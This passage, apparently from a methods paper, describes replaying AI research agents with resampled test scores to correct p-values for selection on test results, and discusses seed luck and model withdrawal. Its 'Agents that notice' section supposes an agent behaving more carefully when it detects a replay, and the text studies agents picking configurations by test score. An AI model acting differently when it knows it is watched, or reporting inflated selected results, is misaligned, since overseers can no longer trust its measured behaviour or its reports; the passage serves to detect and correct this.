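In a simple case, the method should agree with the correction for a known run count. Suppose an agent always reports the best of 20 equally good configurations whose scores are independent, and the winner is 2.2 standard errors above the baseline (p = 0.014). The agent would pick a given configuration 5% of the time overall, but 88% of the time when that configuration scored at least that well. So $\lambda$ is about 17.6 and the corrected p-value is 0.24, the same as the correction for the run count gave. If the agent had chosen by validation score alone, changing the test emails would not affect its choice, and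 the method would correctly leave the p-value unchanged.

Replay is more useful when the agent doesn't follow such a simple rule, for example if it weighs test scores against training time. The swapped-score test on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 is an easier way to find out whether test scores affect an agent's selection, but it doesn't show how much to correct.

Replaying only the last choice misses the choices before it, such as the email agent's decision to delay the extra weight. The log has no scores for what the agent might have tried instead, but a researcher could still replay that decision by giving the agent resampled scores from the first 20 runs and asking what to train next. If the agent's answer often changes with the scores, correcting only for the final choice is not enough.

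### Seeds as data

As with White's reality check, resampling the test emails does not correct for seed luck. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that, for estimators that need fitting, resampling stored predictions understates the uncertainty because it leaves out the variation from refitting.

To correct for seed luck, the researcher would have to resample seeds the way trial participants are resampled. Each seed would come with the scores of all eight configurations trained on it. The researcher would draw a few seeds at random, show the agent only the scores from those seeds, and see which configuration it chose.

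The email agent's five seeds are far too few for the replay, since there are only ten ways to draw two of them. Running 50 seeds for each of the eight configurations would take 400 runs, or 100 GPU-hours, but those runs would make the replay almost unnecessary. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points between seeds, each configuration's mean would have a standard error of less than 0.1 points, so the agent could report all eight means with little effect from seed luck.

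When an agent reports the best seed of a single configuration, counting the seeds is a better correction than replaying the agent. The seeds all test the same hypothesis, and a replay that chose seed 12 instead of seed 7 would still be following the same rule of reporting the highest score.

### Agents that notice and models that disappear

An agent that can tell it is being replayed may behave more carefully than it did the first time. The replays would then show less selection than the original run did, and the correction would be too small. Gunsilius and colleagues gave each replay its own copy of the workspace, with no access to other agents or folders and nothing that would reveal the test. They also checked the immigration logs and found no sign that agents had noticed the missing countries. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, the researcher has to restore the notes too.

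Hiding a replay from the agent is harder with stored training runs, because the agent receives a finished table instead of doing the work that produced it. A researcher could check whether this changes the agent's selection by replaying a few small projects both in full and from stored scores. If the agent picks the best test score less often when it receives the table, replaying from stored scores underestimates selection.

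The method also needs the same model, because a replacement may select differently. On the restaurant data, $\lambda$ was 1.72 for GPT-6-Luna, 1.98 for GPT-6.1-Sol and 1.00 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a reader who replayed one agent's analysis with another could get the wrong correction. Companies withdraw old models, as happened with the Claude model that originally wrote code for The AI Scientist v2. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with public weights, along with the software around it. If only the company can run the model, the user has to do the replays while it is still available and publish them with the paper.
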